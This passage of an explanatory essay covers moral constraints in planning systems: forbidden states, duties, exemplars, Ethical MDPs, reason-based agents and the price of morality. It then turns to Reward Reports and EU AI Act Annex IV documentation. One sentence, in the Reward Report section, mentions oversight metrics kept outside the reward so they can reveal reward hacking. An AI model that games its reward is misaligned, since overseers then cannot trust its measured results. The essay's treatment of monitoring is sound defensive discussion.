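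The test for forbidden states rules out any action with a nonzero chance of leading to one. In the driving example below, a crowd is present on a road 20% of the time, and driving through a crowd at the speed limit is forbidden. The car detects whether a crowd is present before it chooses a speed, so it can drive at the limit when the road is clear. If it had to choose first, the 20% chance would rule out the speed limit on every road.

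The exemplar test has a different weakness. It checks each state separately, so a policy can pass by copying different exemplars at different times. Suppose one exemplary plant operator cuts off East and then West, and another cuts off West and then East. A policy that cuts off East twice passes, because each choice matches what one of the operators did at that point. Moving the moral rule out of the reward doesn't solve the problem that Abel and colleagues found, so the designer still has to add memory to the state.

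The test also rules out every action in a situation that no exemplar faced. Like the sepsis system, it can't find a good option that nobody has tried.

### The price of morality

Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of task value, over all states, from following the best moral policy instead of the best policy without a moral rule:

ψ = maxₛ | V_moral(s) − V_unrestricted(s) |

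The measurement used a simulated car crossing a city with streets, county roads and highways, whose speed limits are 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour respectively. The car can drive at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Pedestrian traffic on each road is light 80% of the time and heavy otherwise. The reward depends only on travel time.

The table shows how much the moral rules worsen the policy's value on three trips, as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value. Value here is travel time, so the percentage is roughly how much longer each trip takes.

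| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: high speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Forbidden: also normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

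Most of the extra driving time in the second row comes from obeying the speed limit, which the unrestricted car always breaks. Slowing from 85 to 75 miles per hour on a highway adds 13% to the driving time, and slowing from 35 to 25 on a city street adds 40%. For a car that never speeds, slowing down for pedestrians adds only about 6% to the driving time of each trip.

The second row is identical to the row for cautious exemplars, although the two rules come from rival ethical theories. Under both rules, the car's best plan is to drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and 10 below it in heavy traffic. The choice of theory therefore mattered less than the details the designer wrote into it. Having the exemplars avoid highways and places such as the school and the college made a much larger difference, nearly doubling the time for the second trip.

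Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car. It was allowed to drive too fast for the conditions at most once per trip on average, and never at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert tried to enforce these limits in two ways, by changing the reward and by defining duties. With duties, every policy was optimal and drove too fast exactly as often as allowed. With rewards, most policies either drove too fast too often or were needlessly slow. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards.

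The study involved only seven people, and its requirement favoured the duties because it was a limit on an average, like the one in the coin-toss example, where every penalty produced too many breaches, too few, or a tie. In the researchers' simulations, the best policy under the duties chose at random between two speeds on one road. The study is good evidence that people struggle to express an average limit through rewards, but weak evidence about rules that a reward can express.

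### Facts that the task does not need

Pedestrians don't slow the car down in this model, so if the only objective were to minimize travel time, a designer who wanted the smallest possible state would leave them out. Including pedestrian traffic doubles the number of road states without reducing travel time.

All three moral tests fail if the states don't record whether a crowd is present. The designer can't forbid driving at the limit only in crowds, and would have to forbid it everywhere or allow it everywhere. Duties have the same problem, because the penalty for careless driving depends on who is nearby. With exemplars, the mistake would be harder to notice. In the records, a careful driver would sometimes go at the limit and sometimes more slowly, with no visible reason. Both speeds would pass the test, so the planner would always choose the faster one, even in a crowd.

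Learning the state automatically, as MuZero does, could make this worse. If pedestrians affect only a moral rule outside the reward, the learned state is likely to omit them, just as it might omit the power plant's backup generators.

The designer therefore has to choose moral facts before writing any moral rule, and can miss some. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife. They recommend telling owners about such limits in the manual, which would warn drivers but wouldn't help the car detect animals.

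### Values inside the model

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, object that this approach needs a new constraint for every new moral principle. Their Ethical MDPs instead represent moral values within the model. The designer lists values, such as prudence or greed, and marks each as positive, negative or neutral. Each transition then promotes a value, betrays it or does not affect it.

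The reward becomes four separate counts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm undone. The planner first finds the policies that do the least harm. Among those, it keeps the ones that do the most good, then picks the one that is best for the task. The ranked driving objectives also follow a strict order, but here the task comes last.

When the planner minimizes harm, it subtracts harm undone from harm caused, but gives repairs slightly less than full credit:

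harm caused − (1 − ε) × harm undone

where ε is a small positive number. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, illustrate this with three policies. The last column applies the formula with ε = 0.1 and no discounting.

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm undone | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
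| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

Blue is best and red is worst, although red does the most good. If repairs earned full credit, blue and green would tie, and an agent would have no reason to avoid a harm it could undo later.

In the 2023 paper, the researchers rebuilt all three of the earlier tests in this form and ran them on the same city map. They calculated the price of morality only from the starting point, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The prices of separate rules don't simply add up when the rules are combined. On the third trip, the price was zero for avoiding highways and schools, 43.6% for cautious driving, and 50.3% for both together. This is probably because the best route for a speeding car already avoided highways and schools, while the best route for a cautious car did not.

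Ethical MDPs do not rank values, so a scratched bumper and a broken leg count equally if each promotes one negative value. Stojanovski and colleagues leave ranking to future work, but counting every harm as 1 already assigns them equal weight, and few people would defend that for these two harms.

### Agents that act on reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) want to avoid scoring moral quality at all. Their example is a robot that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also knock someone off the bridge by walking into them.

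The designers label each state with morally relevant facts, and give the agent rules that turn these facts into obligations:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

If both facts hold and the robot can do what both rules require, both rules apply. If a person on the bridge is blocking the way to someone who is drowning, the rules conflict. The robot then follows the rule with priority, which is the rescue rule in this example, or picks one at random if neither has priority. A filter removes every action that doesn't fit the remaining obligations, and the robot pursues its delivery with the actions that are left.

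The agent can learn its moral rules from a "moral judge", usually a person, who tells it what it should have done and why. If a robot walks past a drowning person, the judge can supply the missing rule. People often find it easier to correct a particular action than to write a general rule or set a weight. The corrections also provide a readable record of reasons, which a reward function does not.

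Baum and colleagues had not yet tested the idea. Dargasz (2025) built a first version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, with a simple program as the judge. In initial tests on simulated bridges, the agent learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them.

Fixed priorities can work poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Dargasz accepts that an agent might push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and considers this arguably justifiable. Suppose the rescue has a 10% chance of success and the person pushed off has a 50% chance of drowning. If the agent waits, one person dies. If it follows its priority and attempts the rescue, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The rule gives the same answer whether the chance of rescue is 10% or 90%, because it depends only on whether someone is drowning and someone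 is on the bridge. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a problem for the approach. A reward function that counted deaths would handle the case better.

### Gaps and conflicts in the rules

A system that follows its rules perfectly can still behave badly if the rules are flawed. Nashed and colleagues write that general and effective sets of rules are "exceedingly difficult to generate" in practice. Even the short list for the simulated car includes a rule with a gap. Svegliato and colleagues define "inconsiderate" driving as driving at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. By itself, this rule would stop a car from driving through a crowd at normal speed but allow it to drive through faster. A second rule prevents this by banning high speed everywhere.

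This seems to have happened in the tests of Ethical MDPs. Stojanovski and colleagues report that the rule against inconsiderate driving added 0% when they used it alone. They describe the rule as covering both normal and high speed. If it did, it should have added as much as their duty to drive slowly in heavy pedestrian traffic, which added between 15% and 22%. Their program probably used a narrower rule that covered only normal speed, so the car could satisfy it by speeding.

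Designers also have to decide whose interests the rules protect. A later paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein), makes this decision part of the model. Svegliato and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace deliberation about which rule to use, and urge developers to keep consulting the people affected.

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the rules, either. If a city's demand for power can exceed its supply, every plan violates a rule that forbids any chance of an outage. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider the rule or the model. This failure can be useful because the developer has to examine the conflict before the system runs. With a weighted reward, the planner would have returned a policy anyway, and the developer might not have noticed the conflict.

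Ethical MDPs avoid this problem, because some policy always does the least harm. But like a strict ranking of driving objectives, they keep the car parked whenever that is even slightly safer, however much good the trip would do.

### Weights inside the duties

Duties come closest to how people usually handle moral conflicts, because they allow small failures. But allowing them requires the weights that the constraint was supposed to avoid. Suppose driving too slowly on an empty road adds 1 penalty point, driving carelessly near pedestrians adds 3, and the tolerance is 3. The car may then drive carelessly once or too slowly three times. The designer has decided that driving carelessly once is as bad as driving too slowly three times, which is the kind of comparison that Chang's work calls into question.

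The tolerance also involves a trade-off between neglect and performance on the task. On the first trip in the table, raising it from 3 to 9 cut the price of morality from 16.1% to 7.9%. Someone has to decide whether this reduction justifies the extra neglect.

A penalty in the reward gives each breach a constant value and lets the number of breaches vary, while a limit bounds the number of breaches and lets the value of each vary. In the coin-toss example, the limit of one breach gives up 4 minutes to prevent one further breach. If the fast drive saved 80 minutes instead of 8, the same limit would give up 40. With a penalty of 5 minutes per breach, the car would stay cautious when the fast drive saves 8 minutes but break the rule twice when it saves 80.

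For an ordinary commute, most people would probably prefer the limit, because a passenger's hurry doesn't reduce the danger to a crowd. For a trip to hospital with a dying patient, 40 minutes may matter more than a second breach. Neither method could take the patient's condition into account unless the designer included it in the state.

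## Writing the choices down: Reward Reports and the EU AI Act

Designers decide whether a patient's condition belongs in the state, often without recording the decision. Nashed and colleagues complain that designers choose states, actions and rewards largely by instinct, with advice from domain experts, and seldom publish their reasons. They point to papers that list a model's variables without justifying them. A model that people can read may get even less scrutiny, because readers assume it is obviously right.

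In research on ethical decision making, designers have an excuse, since the states and rewards are often placeholders for studying some general rule. The excuse no longer holds once they mean to deploy the system. Nashed and colleagues suggest asking:

- Which stakeholders does the model represent?
- Whose expertise did the designers ask for?
- Which approximations did they make, and on what assumptions?
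- Did they borrow parts of the model from another application?
- How did they take account of the larger systems around it?

In the power plant, the reward accounts for households that demand electricity but not those that have stopped demanding it because of the price. The designers of ACAS X appear to have taken their altitude limit from TCAS, where nobody had adjusted it when transponders improved.

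Nashed and colleagues knew of no research on how people design sequential decision systems. The experiment by Booth and colleagues and the driving audit by Knox and colleagues examine part of this process, but both are about rewards. Neither followed a company or hospital team as it chose its states.

### Value judgements in technical choices

Writing a reward function openly involves values, because the designer decides how much each outcome is worth. Choosing states may also involve values, though it looks more like a factual matter of which variables affect the result. The philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives a reason to think so. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example,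 people rightly want better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the ten neighbourhoods' demands for power are independent, and checking would be equivalent to losing 5 points. If a mistake would lose 20 points, the expected loss from not checking is 1 point, so the engineer can reasonably accept the assumption. If a mistake would cut off cooling in a heat wave and lose 2,000 points, the expected loss is 100 points, so the engineer should check, even though the evidence is the same.

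Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever must act on it. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability of 95% is itself accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that people can have a degree of confidence without accepting a further claim about it.

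An MDP follows Jeffrey's division of labour fairly closely. The transition function holds the probabilities, the reward function holds the values, and the planner combines them. But this division works only for uncertainties that the designer includes in the model. With 20 doubtful assumptions, each either true or false, a planner would have to consider over a million versions of the model. Designers therefore accept most assumptions outright to keep the problem tractable, and Rudner's argument applies to each one they accept.

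For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team. The company sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and one project aimed to improve the quality of these leads. "Quality" could mean several things, and the team chose a meaning partly based on what it could measure. It settled on predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. Someone with a score of 490 and a steady income would count as a poor lead, however accurate the predictions were. Passi and Barocas conclude that a project's fairness can depend as much on how people formulate the problem as on the finished model.

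### What goes into a Reward Report

A Reward Report is a document in which designers record what a system optimizes, why they chose that goal, and what they have changed since. An early proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), compares it with datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe trained models. Reward Reports would cover the remaining element of machine learning, the optimization problem.

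The full six-part template comes from *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022). The last column shows invented entries for the power plant.

| Part | What the designers record | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The city's electricity company, since January |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | "We also survey indoor temperatures" |
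| Institutional interface | Whose work the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions | "Tenants cannot appeal against a shutoff" |
| Implementation | Rewards, states, actions, data and learning method | "An outage costs 28 points" |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how far to trust them | "The simulator has no heat waves" |
| System maintenance | Dates for review, events that force an earlier one, and a log of changes | "Review after any outage longer than six hours" |

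The second part separates performance metrics, which are in the reward, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of it. The designers have to explain why they left out each oversight metric. A good reason is that training doesn't push the system to exploit a measure it isn't rewarded for, so the measure can reveal reward hacking. The survey of indoor temperatures would be such a measure for the power plant.

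The 2022 proposal described Reward Reports as documents to write in advance. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to keep updating them, because a deployed system can change the conditions that its designers assumed. They cite Los Gatos in California, where navigation apps reasonably predicted that a short cut was quick, but its small roads jammed once thousands of drivers took it. Retraining on new data also changes a system's behaviour, even if its goal stays the same.

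### An invented freeway exit

One of the worked examples is a hypothetical trial by Caltrans, California's transportation department, at a freeway exit between Oakland and Berkeley. A central program recommends accelerations to automated cars, so that they smooth out the stop-and-go traffic around them. At each step of 0.2 seconds, the reward is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 Σᵢ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle ahead. The program is therefore rewarded for traffic close to 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and loses a little when automated cars follow too closely. A collision ends the simulation, and with it the chance to earn more.

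Gilbert and colleagues wrote an invented log of changes:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | First report, with tests only in simulation |
| January 2021 | The trial starts. Caltrans and the two cities agree to meet about every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Real traffic does worse than the simulation predicted. The designers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
| April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles. Officials start monitoring diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because accidents and driver complaints have not increased |
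| May 2021 | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and make no other substantial changes |
| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles in streets near Emeryville, a neighbouring city. Officials set up a task force |

In June the officials can use the log to connect the residents' complaints to a problem they first noticed ten weeks earlier. Without the log, they might have treated noise in Emeryville as unrelated to a freeway exit. But the log doesn't prevent the harm. The officials see the warning in April and May but act only when people outside the meetings complain. The program's inputs are speeds, gaps and lanes, so it can't distinguish a diesel truck from a car, and the reward doesn't cover the streets beyond the exit.

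Readers can also use the formula to check cases the designers didn't discuss. Before discounting, an hour of complete standstill scores about 0, while one minute of traffic at the target speed followed by a collision scores 7,500 (300 steps at 25 points each). The reward therefore ranks an early crash above gridlock, much as seven of the nine driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit ranked a crash above staying parked.

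The explanation of the weights is less helpful. An automated car that completely closes the gap to the car ahead loses 0.1 points, the same as if the whole traffic stream slowed by 0.1 metres per second. The example's only explanation of how the designers chose this balance is that stakeholders agreed on the parameters to produce specific behaviours. It doesn't explain why they gave following distance so little weight.

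Even in this short, invented history, one part of the report dates the first record of the diesel problem to the February entry, but the problem first appears in the log in April. A company with dozens of systems and frequent updates would find it even harder to keep such documents consistent.

### Reports on real systems

With help from Meta's team, Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using people's reactions. They could not establish how often Meta would retrain the chatbot or what events would prompt a review. They list several possible goals, including keeping up a conversation and learning from feedback, and note that Meta could still change which took priority.

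The report identified a weakness in the feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the messages from the largest version, and flagged about 1% each as off-topic and as nonsensical or incorrect. If people react only to unusually good or bad messages, the chatbot could be much less helpful than the feedback suggests. A model card that gave only test scores would probably not have shown this weakness.

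Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed the real history of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that has run since 1997. Its current ranking gives 90% of the weight to a film's predicted rating and 10% to its recent popularity. According to the report, popularity entered the formula in version 4.0, and the mixture had been found to improve user satisfaction. This answer is more useful than the one about the freeway because someone could repeat the test and disagree with the result.

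There is little public evidence that developers have since adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues opened a repository for contributions, but the published examples, which also include MuZero, are their own work. Researchers are still proposing similar documents, such as the "evidence card" recommended in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026). The card lists every part of the reward, its scale and timing, and the stakeholders who helped choose it. Researchers would also have to vary important weights or time horizons at least once and report the results. Similar tests showed how much the vasopressin result depended on its designers' settings.

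### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. It applies to providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But only systems that the Act classes as high-risk need the technical file described in Annex IV.

According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the file must include the key design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It must also explain what the system optimizes and how much each parameter matters. For an MDP, this would cover the reward function and its weights. The annex doesn't use the terms "state" and "action", but leaving out a patient's condition or a NORMAL price would almost certainly count as a key design choice.

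The duty to record trade-offs covers only those about technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's own requirements. The power plant's trade-off between cheap electricity and outages would appear in the file only if the provider treated it as a key design choice or as part of what the system optimizes.

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. Euronews (2025) gives as examples analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. A program can count as AI without learning from data. The official list of technologies for assessors includes systems based on "search and optimisation",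 which describes a planner.

The table shows how the law would probably treat some of the earlier examples if a company sold them in the EU.

| System | Why it would or would not need the file | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant controller | Needs it if a failure could endanger people, because electricity supply is critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Choosing whom health workers call | Needs it if a public authority uses the system to decide who is eligible for a service | 2 December 2027 |
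| Sepsis treatment adviser | Needs it if medical device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car or airliner collision avoidance | Separate vehicle or aviation law applies | No direct duty |

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates in July 2026, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers therefore do not yet need an Annex IV file.

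The regulation left Annex IV unchanged but lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, provide the information it requires on a simplified form. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, so the duty for medical systems could be reduced before it takes effect.

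Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without the file until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from having to reconstruct old decisions, but it also favours designs that nobody revisits, which are the most likely to retain outdated assumptions.

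### Who reads the file

The provider writes the file for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before sale. Among the uses that count as high-risk in themselves, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems. The provider of a program that sorts CVs checks its own compliance, so its file may go unread until an authority asks for it.

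Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority if their work requires it. Job applicants and patients have no general right to read the documents.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep reward functions secret. A company may have spent years tuning its weights, which a competitor could copy quickly if they were published. People could also exploit a published formula, for example by learning which answers a CV-screening program rewards. But a company could often publish what its weights imply without publishing the weights. A maker of self-driving cars could state how many kilometres per collision are enough for its reward function to favour continuing to drive. The public would learn more about the accepted risk from that figure than from the code, and the figure would reveal much less to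 competitors.

### Empty answers and missing people

A provider can complete a form without disclosing anything useful. Asked about the weights, it could write "We set the outage penalty to reflect the importance of reliable supply". A more useful answer would be "if the penalty were below about 6 points, the plant would charge low prices and risk more shortages", which gives a resident or regulator something to object to. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends a sensitivity test that would push designers towards such answers, and Annex IV could do the same if authorities insisted on it.

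The EU's AI Office can demand explanations about the systems it supervises and impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. It can therefore obtain details that a vague form leaves out, provided its staff know what to ask. An official who has never heard of potential-based reward shaping is unlikely to ask whether an agent could go in circles to collect the same progress bonus repeatedly.

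Participation is a larger gap in the law. The technical file has to cover the provider's assumptions about the people affected, but Annex IV doesn't require the provider to ask those people whether the assumptions are right. Reward Reports go further by including questions about whose interests are involved, what role those people will have in later reports and how people can contest a decision. One suggested trigger for a review is a demand from a group with the power to require an audit.

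Even so, the freeway example shows how easily designers can invite the wrong people. Oakland and Berkeley could contest the system's performance every six weeks, but Emeryville, which received the diesel traffic, could not. Nobody could have listed everyone affected in advance, because the harm appeared where the designers weren't monitoring. A complaints channel open to anyone is therefore a useful supplement to a list of stakeholders.

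Consultation has drawbacks too. Meetings take time, the people who attend may not represent those who can't, and residents of two neighbourhoods may want opposite things. A system that lets health workers state priorities in plain language gives staff a say, but not the mothers waiting for a call. These are reasons to choose participants carefully and to record disagreements, since a report stating only that "stakeholders agreed" omits who took part and whose views were overruled.

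### Assumptions that fail later

The first version of a document can't record mistakes that nobody knows about yet. Nashed and colleagues argue that flaws in a sequential decision model are "nearly impossible to uncover" until the system acts in the real world. This claim is too strong for rewards, where simple arithmetic can reveal some faults in advance, but it is more convincing for states and transitions. For example, no calculation from the freeway reward would have predicted which streets the diesel drivers would choose instead.

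The AI Act partly allows for this. The technical file must include a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027. An earlier version of the law would have let the Commission impose a standard template, but the new regulation removed that power to give companies more flexibility.

Monitoring works best when the designers have written down what would prove them wrong. Officials who review a system every six weeks can miss the same old assumption each time, as the invented officials did in May. A more specific entry would name the event that makes the assumption obsolete. For the altitude limit, it could have read, "Review this when most aircraft can report whether they are on the ground."
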